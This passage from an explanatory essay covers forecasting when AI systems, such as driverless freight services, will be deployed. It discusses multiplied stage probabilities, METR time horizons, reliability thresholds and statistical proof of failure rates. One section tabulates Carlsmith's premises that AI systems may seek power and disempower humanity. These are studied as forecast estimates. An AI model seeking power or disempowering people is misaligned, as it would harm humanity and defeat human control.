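The essay gives a 38% chance of avoiding all five kinds of derailment over about twenty years. If the risk is the same every year, three and a half years without a derailment raise the chance for the remaining period to 45%, and the final product from 0.40% to 0.47%. Technical progress can raise the product more. If the first three steps were certain and the other seven estimates stayed the same, it would be 10%. A forecaster would have to raise the later estimates too to get above 10%, and success at the first three steps would be a good reason to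 do so.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that people should never forecast by multiplying the probabilities of successive stages. The article *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates his argument with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and concluded that his overall chance was at most about 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six. A 50% chance at each of the remaining two would have given him a 25% chance of winning the nomination, but his chance on prediction markets was 75%.

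The article acknowledges that one surprising win doesn't prove the 2% estimate was too low when it was made. The clearer mistake is in the last two stages. A candidate who has survived the first four is probably much stronger than Silver thought, so his chances of surviving the fifth and sixth should each be well above 50%.

Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky's diagnosis in full. It names three problems:

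- People multiply absolute probabilities when they should multiply conditional ones. Even those who know better tend not to adjust enough, because imagining that Trump has won four stages changes their minds less than watching him do it.
- They overlook alternative routes, so some of the stages they list are not really necessary.
- They avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list can make anything look unlikely. A sceptic has a motive to keep adding stages.

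Yudkowsky's third problem can make a forecast far too low. Suppose an event really has a 90% chance and a forecaster divides it into eight equally likely steps. Each step then needs a conditional chance of 98.7%. A forecaster who gives each step 85%, thinking that suitably modest, will end up with 27% for the event.

Yudkowsky calls the approach "a doomed methodology" and named one of Kaufman's posts as an especially bad example. The post estimated the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would work. Kaufman replied that all his probabilities were conditional, as a footnote in the post explained, and that he saw no alternative route likely enough to matter. He had also wanted cryonics to work, so he had little motive to be sceptical. He admitted that it is hard to imagine earlier successes vividly enough, and that his first version contained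 so many "other" ways to fail that together they came to 75%.

Kaufman's broader defence is that breaking up a large, uncertain question makes people think through the steps and helps them avoid excessive optimism about plans. He points out that businesses routinely estimate what share of visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates at each stage, with fairly good results. This example supports his case less than it seems to, because a business can measure each rate on thousands of visitors. It also measures the later rates only on people who passed the earlier stages, so those rates are automatically conditional on the earlier ones. Someone forecasting the first driverless freight service in a state has no such data.

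*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite error, in which assigning moderate probabilities to many separate routes can make an event look too likely. If ten routes each have a 10% chance of success and are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. The chance is much lower if the same obstacle blocks most of them.

### Comparing the product with a direct estimate

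One check is to estimate the final outcome directly and compare it with the product. In 2022 and 2023, the forecasting company Good Judgment had its superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records, assess a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The report estimates the chance that power-seeking AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 by multiplying the conditional probabilities of six premises. Carlsmith published both sets of numbers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023).

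| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems of the relevant kind become feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 25% |
| This leads to the disempowerment of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
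| **Product** | **5%** | **0.2%** |
| **Stated overall estimate** | **5%** | **1%** |

The superforecasters' overall estimate was five times the product of their median estimates for each premise. A gap like this would be expected if they found it hard to condition on the earlier premises, and the survey included a question about this concern. But some of the gap may come from combining different people's answers. Multiplying the group's medians can give a number that few members would accept, even if each member's own estimates are consistent.

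In the freight example, a forecaster might multiply the four chances and get 6% by year four, but have a direct estimate of 20%. A correlation of 0.5 would explain the gap, according to the one-factor table. An alternative route missing from the list, or wishful thinking in the direct estimate, could also explain it. The comparison gives the forecaster a reason to check all three explanations, but it can't show which number is right.

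### Does splitting a question improve forecasts?

Good Judgment's *Inside a Superforecaster's Toolbox* recommends breaking a big question into parts, estimating each one "independently", and recombining them. Anyone who took "independently" literally would make the first mistake Yudkowsky describes. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a review by the blogger niplav, found hardly any research on whether multiplying probabilities works for yes-or-no questions. Most studies tested other kinds of decomposition, such as splitting a sales forecast into trend and seasonal parts.

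*The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability forecasts* (Wright, Saunders and Ayton, 1988) reports the test closest to a deployment forecast. Its 36 subjects forecast real events, including compound ones that required several things to happen. The researchers also combined the subjects' separate and conditional probabilities into forecasts of the compound events. These combined forecasts were no better calibrated than the direct ones, and no better at separating events that happened from those that did not. The subjects were untrained, so the study does not rule out a benefit for experts, but it provides no evidence that splitting a forecast into parts improves it in itself.

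Results for quantities are more mixed. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, asked 280 people to estimate ten numbers, either directly or by splitting each number into parts and multiplying their estimates of the parts. Splitting improved estimates for five of the six large numbers. Direct estimates of annual US car accidents were typically wrong by a factor of 93, while estimates made by splitting were wrong by a factor of 1.9. But splitting worsened estimates for three of the four small numbers. For annual immigration from Argentina, the typical error grew from a factor of 5 to a factor of 47. MacGregor and Armstrong concluded that the method works when the target is extreme and uncertain and the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. They also warned that errors in the same direction compound, so two 20% overestimates multiply to a 44% overestimate.

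A deployment date might meet the first condition but often fails the second. The date of a permit may be no easier to predict than the date of the launch that requires it.

Henrion, Fischer and Mullin's *Divide and conquer?* (1993) studied whole distributions instead of single estimates. Splitting a quantity into parts made no significant difference to the accuracy of people's medians or to how well their ranges matched the truth, but it reversed their bias. Direct estimates tended to be too low, and too many true values fell above people's 99th percentile. Estimates built from parts tended to be too high, and too many true values fell below the 1st percentile. The quantities were almanac facts, so the direction of the bias may not carry over to dates, but the result suggests that splitting can replace one bias with another.

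The most favourable experiments used a different calculation. In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996) had graduate business students answer 32 general-knowledge questions. Estimates built from conditional probabilities were more accurate and more consistent than direct ones. This method involves choosing a related event, estimating the chance of the answer with and without it, and taking a weighted average, as in the earlier calculation about the Teamsters' lawsuit. Averaging tends to cancel random errors, whereas multiplying down a chain of steps lets them build up, so the success of averaging is weak evidence for multiplying.

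More recent tests use AI models as the forecasters. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested four models from 2024 on 100 questions with 38 prompts. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. Asking the models to break the event into parts made the score worse by 0.007, too little to distinguish from chance. Asking them to use Bayesian reasoning, which means updating a starting probability as evidence comes in, made it clearly worse, by 0.030.

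Stronger models with access to research seem to benefit more from sub-questions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write three to five informative sub-questions for each of 500 questions about real events. GPT-5 researched and answered the sub-questions, and Gemini 3 Pro made the final forecast. The Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. The agents researched the sub-questions two days after the main questions, which gave the sub-questions a slight advantage. More importantly, Gemini 3 Pro read the answers as additional background and estimated the probability directly instead of multiplying them, so the gain may come from the extra research and not from the splitting.

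Bosse and colleagues also noticed that questions about whether a large institution will carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolve "no". A forecaster predicting whether a permit will be granted soon could use that record without splitting the permit process into smaller steps.

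## How long it takes to become reliable enough and to prove it

A forecaster can come closer to calculating a date for the safety record than for the other three prerequisites in the freight example. First, the system has to reach the required success rate, the share of tasks it must complete correctly before those responsible will deploy it. Then someone has to collect enough evidence to show that it has done so. Better AI shortens the first stage, but the length of the second depends mainly on how much people use or test the system.

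### How reliable is reliable enough

Suppose each success is worth v, each failure costs C, and the system succeeds with probability p. Its average gain per task is pv − (1 − p)C, which is positive when

p > C/(v + C).

If a failure costs as much as a success is worth, a system has to succeed more than half the time to be worth using. If a failure costs 99 times as much, the required success rate is 99%, and at 999 times it is 99.9%. Each tenfold rise in the cost of failure adds roughly one nine to the required rate.

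The formula helps explain why people already use unreliable agents heavily. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, a November 2026 report on the company's own researchers, puts agents' success rate at 25% for writing code for the systems that run its models. Using agents at that rate is worthwhile if a failure loses less than a third of the value a success adds, which is plausible when a researcher can glance at bad code and throw it away.

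The condition so far assumes that the task would be left undone without AI. If a person would otherwise do it with success rate q, and the AI system saves an amount s per task, the condition becomes p > q − s/(v + C). When the stakes are high, a cheaper system still has to be almost as reliable as a person. For example, if a success is worth $100, a failure costs $9,900, and people succeed 99.5% of the time, a saving of $20 per task lowers the required success rate only to 99.3%.

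Checking the work makes a much bigger difference. With the same $100 and $9,900, and no person to do the task instead, the required success rate is 99%. If a reviewer who costs $10 per task catches 90% of failures before they do harm, the required rate falls to about 92%. A company may therefore launch a checked service long before an unchecked one, so a forecaster needs to know which kind of service the milestone describes.

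An average success rate can also be the wrong number to compare with the threshold. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), users adopt a tool if its expected error is below a cutoff that depends on the stakes, but they can't see which tasks it does well. Gans compares the tool to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres, where longer spans are more dangerous. The average span is 5 metres, but people spend 80% of the crossing on the long spans, so the average they experience is 6.8 metres. Someone who tolerates at most 6 metres will refuse to cross. If they could tell the spans apart, they could use the short ones safely. Similarly, a company that knows where its system is reliable can deploy it there before the average rate is high enough.

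### From a success rate to a date

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes horizons for success rates of 50% and 80%, mostly on software tasks. A forecaster who needs the horizon at 99% has to assume a curve relating success rate to task length.

Toby Ord proposed a very simple one in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each minute's worth of human work. Statisticians call this a constant hazard. If the agent gets through h hours of work half the time, it gets through 2h hours a quarter of the time, so its chance of completing a task of length t is

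S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

Here h is the 50% horizon, which acts as the agent's half-life. Setting S(t) = p and solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate p: t = h × log₂(1/p).

If all the horizons double every D months, the horizon at rate p will reach today's value of h in D × log₂(h/t) months. METR's original data showed a doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to its notes on a later version of the test (METR, 2026). More recent accounts, such as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), report a doubling time of four months.

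| Success rate | Horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon | Lag at a 4-month doubling time | Lag at a 7-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3 | 7 months | 11 months |
| 90% | 1/7 | 11 months | 19 months |
| 99% | 1/69 | 24 months | 43 months |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 38 months | 66 months |

Going from 99% to 99.9% reliability takes log₂ 10, or 3.3, doublings. An extra nine therefore takes about 13 months at the faster pace and 23 at the slower one.

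In practice the forecaster is unsure of both the required rate and the doubling time. Suppose a company wants to hand over tasks that take a person eight hours, and the best system has a 50% horizon of 16 hours. (Both numbers are invented.) The system now completes 71% of such tasks, and the model gives these waits, in months:

| Doubling time | 95% required | 99% required | 99.9% required |
|---|---|---|---|
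| 3 months | 8 | 15 | 25 |
| 4 months | 11 | 20 | 34 |
| 7 months | 19 | 36 | 59 |

If the doubling time is known to be four months, uncertainty about the required rate spreads the date over 23 months. If the required rate is known to be 99%, uncertainty about the doubling time spreads it over 21 months. When both are uncertain, the dates span 51 months, more than the two ranges added together, because the wait is the number of doublings multiplied by the length of each. Slower doubling therefore adds more delay when the required rate is higher.

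Some of this doubt has nothing to do with AI. A forecaster may know the cost of a failure only to within a factor of ten, perhaps because no court has ruled on who pays. In that case, even with a perfect forecast of the technology, the forecaster can't predict the date more precisely than to within about 13 months.

### Testing the constant-hazard model

Ord's model predicts that the 50% horizon is about three times as long as the 80% horizon, but METR's measurements generally show a larger gap. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), which introduced the method, found that 50% horizons were four to six times as long. For GPT-5, a forum post by tdko gives METR's figures as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 5.5. For Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, an analysis by METR implies about 12 hours at 50% and 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%,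 a ratio of about ten.

METR uses a different curve, with a second parameter β for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), so the horizon at rate p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

For Opus 4.6, the two horizons imply that β is about 0.6. Extending the curve to higher success rates gives much longer lags than the constant-hazard model does, still assuming a four-month doubling time:

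| Success rate | Opus 4.6 horizon, constant hazard | Opus 4.6 horizon, METR's curve | Lag, constant hazard | Lag, METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 1.2 hours | 7 months | 13 months |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 19 seconds | 24 months | 45 months |
| 99.9% | 1 minute | 0.4 seconds | 38 months | 67 months |

A forecaster shouldn't take the 19 seconds literally. According to METR's analysis, a few failures on very easy tasks can flatten the whole curve. When METR's analyst counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 9 and the 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours. That lowers the ratio between the two horizons to roughly four, close to Ord's prediction.

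Failures on easy tasks may determine whether a model can reach 99.9% reliability. One of METR's alternative curves assumes that a model fails even the easiest tasks 0.5% of the time, a figure inspired by research on human error. On that curve, the model can't reach a 99.9% success rate on tasks of any length, and longer time horizons alone wouldn't change that. A forecaster who takes this assumption seriously should assign some probability to never reaching milestones that need very high reliability, unless developers find another way to remove such errors.

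Ord has since moved away from assuming a constant hazard. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) quotes his later view that hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". The evidence came from fitting a Weibull curve, S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ), where the hazard is constant if κ = 1 and declines if κ is smaller. Gus Hamilton found κ values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. Using this curve means dividing each constant-hazard lag by κ, so the 99% horizon lags the 50% horizon by 27 to 41 months instead of 24.

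Zhao shows that we cannot tell from such curves whether the hazard declines within a task. Suppose every task has a constant hazard, but some are harder than others of the same length. The tasks still going well after many hours are mostly those with low hazards, so the average hazard falls even though each task's hazard stays the same. Repeated attempts at the same task can help distinguish these explanations. For the five frontier models in METR's older data, Zhao's comparison of paired attempts is evidence against a declining hazard, under assumptions that can't be verified from the data. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

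The cause of failures makes little difference to a forecast of the average success rate, but a good deal to what a company can do about them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always completes about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon, always fails another third, and has mixed results on the rest. Suppose it succeeds half the time on the mixed third and the company can recognise a success. Three tries would then raise the success rate from 50% to only 62.5%, because retrying doesn't help with tasks that the model always fails. If every attempt at every task had an independent 50% chance of success, three tries would raise the rate to 87.5%. The company would do better to find out which tasks the model always completes and automate those.

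The starting point is uncertain too. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. At a four-month doubling time, progress from the low end to the high end would take 15 months. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the task suite it was using in May 2026, and had timed people on only 5 of that suite's 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

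Changing the kind of task can shift the date further. METR (2026) reports that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, a lag of 21 to 27 months at the same pace. A forecast for an agent that books freight through websites should therefore start from a much shorter horizon than a forecast for an agent that writes code.

### Does real work lag behind the benchmarks?

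Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026) argues that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real jobs. Using data on agents inside AI companies, Naam puts the 80% horizon for real research work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates of METR's horizon, based on the models' scores on a general capability index, are 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's. Naam also finds that the gap grew from June to October.

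If the gap stayed at 33-fold, real work would lag behind the benchmark by five doublings, or about 20 months at one doubling every four months. If the gap keeps growing, forecasts can't assume a fixed lag.

OpenAI's published figures allow a rough check. From March to October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a curve of METR's type to the midpoints of these bands for each month gives a 50% horizon that rises from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, doubling every five months. But the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, which would mean a doubling time of about 18 months. Each curve rests on only two points, and the 80% horizons are extrapolated well below the range of the data. Still, the results are consistent with Naam's account of slow growth at 80%, and they suggest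 that the slowdown may affect high reliability much more than progress in general.

That would be a problem for the lag table, which assumes that horizons at every success rate grow at the same pace. Kwa and colleagues did find nearly the same doubling time at 80% success as at 50% (204 days and 207 days), but they tested earlier models on benchmark tasks. They couldn't measure horizons at 95% with confidence.

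There are good reasons to doubt the size of Naam's gap:

- METR times people who are new to a project. An expert who already knows the code may be up to ten times faster, as Naam acknowledges. If OpenAI and Google estimate the time for such an expert, a factor of ten comes from the choice of clock, and the remaining gap is three- or fourfold.
- His benchmark figure is itself an extrapolation. An estimate 33 times OpenAI's 16 minutes is nearly nine hours, whereas he gives 4 hours as METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model.
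- Researchers choose which tasks to delegate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that such choices may explain part of the improvement. If researchers learned to pick suitable tasks, real progress was slower than the figures suggest. If they handed over harder tasks of the same length as the agents improved, it was faster.

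Human help, on the other hand, makes the reported success rates too high for a milestone that requires an agent to work alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the September report that first published such rates, found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months.

Few people dispute Naam's broader point that benchmark tasks are easier than real work of the same length. METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than most paid work and found that agents did worse on messier ones. In November it published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite includes open-ended tasks such as designing an AI evaluation, and METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according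 to Newsroom America. It adds that people disagree about how to interpret the gap between benchmarks and real work. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, for example, the commentator Richard Hanania uses Naam's chart against a critic who extrapolated METR's trend to very early dates for advanced AI.

The sensible starting point for a deployment forecast is the success rate on the actual job, if someone has measured it. If nobody has, a lag of six months to two years behind the benchmark seems reasonable, with a longer lag for milestones that need high reliability.

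### Proving a failure rate

Reaching 99.9% doesn't by itself persuade an insurer. Suppose a system fails at rate f per task and the tasks are independent. Its chance of completing n tasks without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. The tester wants enough tasks that a system as bad as f would get through them all only 5% of the time:

1. Set (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. Take natural logarithms: n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.
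3. For small f, ln(1 − f) is about −f, so n ≈ 3/f.

By what statisticians call the rule of three, a tester needs about 300 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that a system fails no more than 1% of the time, and about 3,000 to show that it fails no more than 0.1% of the time. This is also why METR publishes no 99% horizon. Even a model that completed all of the roughly 230 tasks in METR's suite would only be shown to have a failure rate below 1.3%, and the suite mixes tasks of a few seconds with tasks of many hours. Running each task several times adds little if the model tends to get the same result each time.

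Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND did this calculation for driving, using miles instead of tasks, in their 2016 report *Driving to Safety*. American drivers were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless vehicle is at least as safe, its maker would need 3/(1.09 per 100 million), or about 275 million miles, without a death. Injuries are more common, at about 77 per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to show the same for injuries.

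California's rules, by comparison, require a million test miles. A million miles without a death would show only that deaths occur less than once in 333,000 miles, a limit 275 times the human rate. Even for injuries, a million miles would be too few to establish how the cars compare with human drivers. The test miles can reveal common faults, but the department has to judge the risk of rare disasters from the safety case and other evidence.

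A vehicle can be safe enough and still fail the test through bad luck. If its true death rate is r times the human rate, its chance of covering 275 million miles without a death is e^(−3r):

| True death rate, compared with human drivers | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| Equal | 5% |
| One half | 22% |
| One fifth | 55% |
| One tenth | 74% |

So the date of proof is uncertain even for someone who knows exactly how safe the vehicle is. After one death, the maker could extend the test to about 435 million miles and claim the same limit with the same confidence, as long as no second death occurs. Strictly, it should plan for this before the test starts. If the vehicle only just meets the required rate, proving it will probably take a very long time, so the maker may save time by improving the vehicle first.

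### Adding what people already believe

The rule of three ignores everything known before the test. A Bayesian estimate combines that knowledge with the test results. For rare events, the usual choice is the gamma–Poisson model. The forecaster describes the unknown failure rate with a gamma distribution, which has a shape a and an amount of exposure b, as though they had already seen a failures in b miles. After k failures in n more miles, the shape becomes a + k and the exposure b + n. The new average estimate of the rate is

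(a + k)/(b + n).

Take a = 1 and b = 92 million miles, so that the forecaster's initial average equals the human death rate. With this choice, the vehicle has a 63% chance of being safer than people before it has driven a mile. After 275 million miles, the results look like this:

| Deaths in 275 million miles | Estimated rate, compared with human drivers | Chance that the vehicle is safer | Total miles needed for a 95% chance |
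|---|---|---|---|
| None | one quarter | 98% | 183 million |
| One | one half | 91% | 343 million |

The prior belief counts as 92 million miles of driving, so it reduces the required distance by that amount in both rows. One death nearly doubles the required distance, so a forecaster who expects about one death during the test should not use the date from the first row.

The difficulty is to justify the prior. An engineer may be able to defend one statement, such as "there is an even chance that this vehicle is at least ten times as safe as people", but not a whole curve. Conservative Bayesian inference uses only that statement and then assumes the least favourable prior that fits it. Let θ be the chance that the failure rate is at most ε, and let f be the limit to prove. In the least favourable case, the good half of the engineer's statement is only just true, with a rate of exactly ε,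 and otherwise the rate is just above f. After n miles without a failure, the chance that the rate is below f is then at least

θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−fn)).

With ε at a tenth of the human death rate, reaching 95% takes:

- about 76 million miles if θ is 90%
- about 300 million if θ is 50%
- about 524 million if θ is 10%.

An even chance that the vehicle is very safe therefore doesn't reduce the required distance below that given by the rule of three, because leaving the rest of the prior unspecified makes the estimate more cautious. Strong engineering evidence, however, cuts the distance by almost three-quarters.

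Under the conservative method, a single death can eliminate all the prior confidence in the vehicle. The engineer's statement allows for a vehicle that never kills anyone, and in the least favourable case all the confidence was in that possibility, which a death rules out. To avoid this, the assessor has to assume a minimum death rate. If that minimum is a hundredth of the human rate, then with θ at 50% and one death, the required distance is about 700 million miles. An assessor who considers only a more realistic range of good vehicles would require fewer miles, but would have to defend that choice.

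### From miles to years

Kalra and Paddock imagined 100 vehicles driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. This fleet would cover 21.9 million miles a year and take about twelve and a half years to reach 275 million. Aurora's planned 200 trucks would cover about 22 million miles a year if each drove about 110,000.

A growing fleet gets there much sooner. If the fleet starts at m miles a year and doubles every year, it covers m(2ᵗ − 1)/ln 2 miles in t years. The time to reach M miles is therefore

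t = log₂(1 + M × ln 2/m).

For 275 million miles, this gives 3.3 years. If the regulator demanded ten times as many miles, the fixed fleet would need about 126 years and the growing fleet 6.5. Uncertainty about how much evidence the regulator will demand therefore widens the range of possible dates far more when the fleet is fixed. The growth rate also matters. If the fleet grew by 50% a year instead of 100%, the 275 million miles would take 4.5 years.

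But regulators and insurers may not let a fleet grow until they have seen a safety record that only a large fleet can provide. If Aurora reached its target of 30,000 trucks, they could cover 275 million miles in about a month, but regulators and insurers would need to trust the company a good deal before it could expand that far. A company could expand in steps, using a small fleet to show that it rarely has the more common kinds of accident, then a larger one to test for rarer kinds. A forecaster should treat each step as a separate prerequisite with its own date instead of assuming that the fleet doubles smoothly. A company could also build its record earlier by driving in a state with looser rules, if other states accept that record.

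Each extra nine of reliability adds 3.3 doublings to the first stage, becoming reliable enough, and multiplies the exposure needed for the second stage, proving it, by ten. When stakes are low, the first stage is usually longer. An agent that needs 99% reliability may take two years to reach it, then need only 300 successful tasks as proof, which a busy office could complete in weeks. With a fixed fleet and a limit as strict as the human death rate, proving that level of safety could take far longer than reaching it.

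### When the software changes

These calculations assume that the system stays the same while its record grows. Aurora replaced its hardware in July 2026, and driving software changes much more often. METR's list of measurements includes five models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series between August 2025 and April 2026, about one every two months. A company that wanted 3,000 failure-free tasks from each new model would have to run and check about 50 a day.

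After an update, a developer could start again from zero or count all the old evidence, which is risky because an update that fixes one fault can introduce another. If a vehicle maker updated its software every three months and counted only the miles since the last update, it would need about 5,000 of Kalra and Paddock's round-the-clock vehicles to reach 275 million miles before the next update.

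A compromise is to discount old miles. Suppose each update multiplies the value of all earlier miles by w, and the fleet drives m miles between updates. After many updates, the record is worth

m + wm + w²m + … = m/(1 − w).

The fixed fleet of 100 vehicles drives about 5.5 million miles (m) between quarterly updates. Even if each update preserves 90% of the value of the old evidence, the record will never be worth more than 55 million miles. To reach 275 million, each update would have to preserve at least 98%. A developer with a small fleet and frequent updates may therefore never be able to prove that its vehicle is safe, however safe it is.

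The mileage does not determine the right value of w. An engineer might defend a high value for a change to the truck's map display and a low one for a new version of its path-planning software. Rerunning old dangerous situations in simulation can help, but it mostly tests for faults someone has already thought of. The maker could also freeze the software until the proof is complete, but then its trucks would keep driving with faults it already knows how to fix.

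## How learning about one prerequisite moves the median

News about a deployment usually concerns one prerequisite. For example, a regulator might announce a decision date or an insurer might pull out, while the other prerequisites stay as uncertain as before. The forecast should move by an amount that depends mostly on whether that prerequisite was likely to be the last one met.

### Good, bad and merely sharper news

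In the freight example, four independent prerequisites each have a median wait of four years, and the median for the service is 10.6 years. Suppose a forecaster learns something about the permits and nothing about the other three prerequisites. The company may already have the permits, they may be coming late, or the regulator may name a date that exactly matches the forecaster's median, which removes the uncertainty about the permits without changing their median.

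| News about the permits | Median wait for the service | Average wait | Chance of launch within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No news | 10.6 years | 12.0 years | 3% |
| Already in place | 9.1 years | 10.6 years | 7% |
| Coming at exactly year 4 | 9.1 years | 10.7 years | 0% |
| Coming at exactly year 12 | 12 years | 14.0 years | 0% |

Learning that the permits will arrive in year four moves the median as far as learning that they are already in place. There is only a one-in-eight chance that the other three prerequisites will all be in place by year four, so the company could rarely use the permits sooner. The firm date helps because it rules out a long delay. Without it, there was a 16% chance that the permits would still be missing after 10.6 years.

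The same news that brings the median forward by a year and a half also rules out a launch within three years, so a forecaster should lower the chance of driverless freight in that period from 3% to zero.

If the permit date is known, the median launch date for the service is the later of that date and 9.1 years. Even a firm permit date in year 10, six years later than the forecaster expected, therefore lowers the median, because it rules out a longer wait for permits. A firm date in year 12 raises the median, since the other three prerequisites have a 67% chance of being ready by then and the service will probably launch as soon as the permits arrive.

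Learning more precisely how long a prerequisite will take barely moves the median if that prerequisite was unlikely to be the one holding up deployment. Suppose the permits had a median of one year instead of four. Learning that they will take exactly one year would then move the median for the service by about five days.

Doubt about a required condition tends to delay a forecast, but when any one of several routes is enough, doubt about one of them tends to bring the forecast forward. With two independent routes to insurance, each with a median of four years, the median wait is two years. If the company learns that one route will take exactly four years, the median wait rises to four, because that route can no longer succeed early.

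Learning about one prerequisite changes the forecast more when the prerequisites are linked, because it also changes the odds of the others. In the earlier example with a favourable and an unfavourable future, the three other prerequisites have a 37% chance of all being in place by the end of 2030. If the forecaster learns that the permits will be in place by then, that chance rises to 66%, because the favourable future becomes much more likely. If the prerequisites were independent, the chance would be 12.5% both before and after the news.

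### What a forecaster can expect before the news comes

A forecaster who expects to raise an estimate next month should raise it now. *Polarization is not standard Bayesian* states the principle, known as the martingale property: present beliefs must match one's best estimate of one's later beliefs. For a launch date T and a piece of news Y, it takes the form of the law of total expectation:

E[T] = E[E[T | Y]].

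The inner term is the average date after hearing the news, and the outer average is taken over everything the news might be. The table's first row gives an average wait of 12.0 years. Learning the permit date might change that to 10.7 or 14.0, but the average of the possible new values, weighted by their probabilities, is still 12.0.

A companion law covers the spread:

Var(T) = E[Var(T | Y)] + Var(E[T | Y]).

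The first term is the average variance that remains after the news, and the second is the variance of the new averages. The second can't be negative, so news can't increase the variance on average. In the freight example, the variance is about 47 squared years, and learning the exact permit date would reduce it to about 37 on average.

A particular piece of news can still leave a forecaster less certain. Suppose insurance has a 90% chance of arriving in year 2 and a 10% chance of arriving in year 12, and then a bad crash makes the two dates equally likely. The standard deviation rises from three years to five. This is consistent with the law as long as other possible news would have reduced the variance by enough to compensate.

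This rule doesn't hold for medians. Before learning the exact permit date, the forecaster can calculate an 84% chance that the news will make the median for the service earlier and a 16% chance that it will make it later. The shifts later are larger, but not quite enough to offset the shifts earlier, so the new median averages 10.3 years, about four months sooner than the old one. A forecaster who reports medians can therefore expect the forecast to move in a particular direction without having made a mistake.

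The law of total expectation can't be applied to launch dates if the launch might never happen. It still applies to the probability of launch by any fixed date, which is another reason to publish several of these probabilities alongside the median.

A forecaster also learns something when time passes and a prerequisite has not been met. *Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis, 2023) argues that when an event might happen at any moment, a rational forecast can move steadily in one direction. Such a forecast usually declines gradually and occasionally jumps. Suppose a permit has a 50% chance of arriving within four years, following the exponential curve from the freight example. 84% of the time, the permit won't arrive in the first year, and the chance of meeting the same deadline will fall to 41%. The other 16% of the time, it will arrive during that year and the chance will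 rise to 100%, so the average forecast after one year is still 50%.

The same thing happens to the median for the freight service. There is a 50% chance that none of the four prerequisites arrives in the first year. If none does, the median is still 10.6 years away, so its calendar date is one year later than before.

Real forecasters may also be slow to update. *Is Metaculus slow to update* tested this on about 1,000 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus by checking whether a rise in the crowd's forecast on one day made another rise more likely the next day. It found that a rise made another rise less likely. This is some evidence against slow updating from day to day, but the test would not detect a slow drift over months, which matters more for deployment forecasts.

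### Forecasts with two humps

Some forecasts have two likely periods with an unlikely one between them. *METR Time Horizons*, an early-2026 forum post, describes a view once held by some people inside AI companies. They thought AI progress came largely from buying more chips, so the companies might reach AGI during the rapid scale-up of the 2020s. If the companies didn't, the scale-up would become unaffordable after about 2030, progress would slow, and AGI would take many more years of small gains in efficiency.

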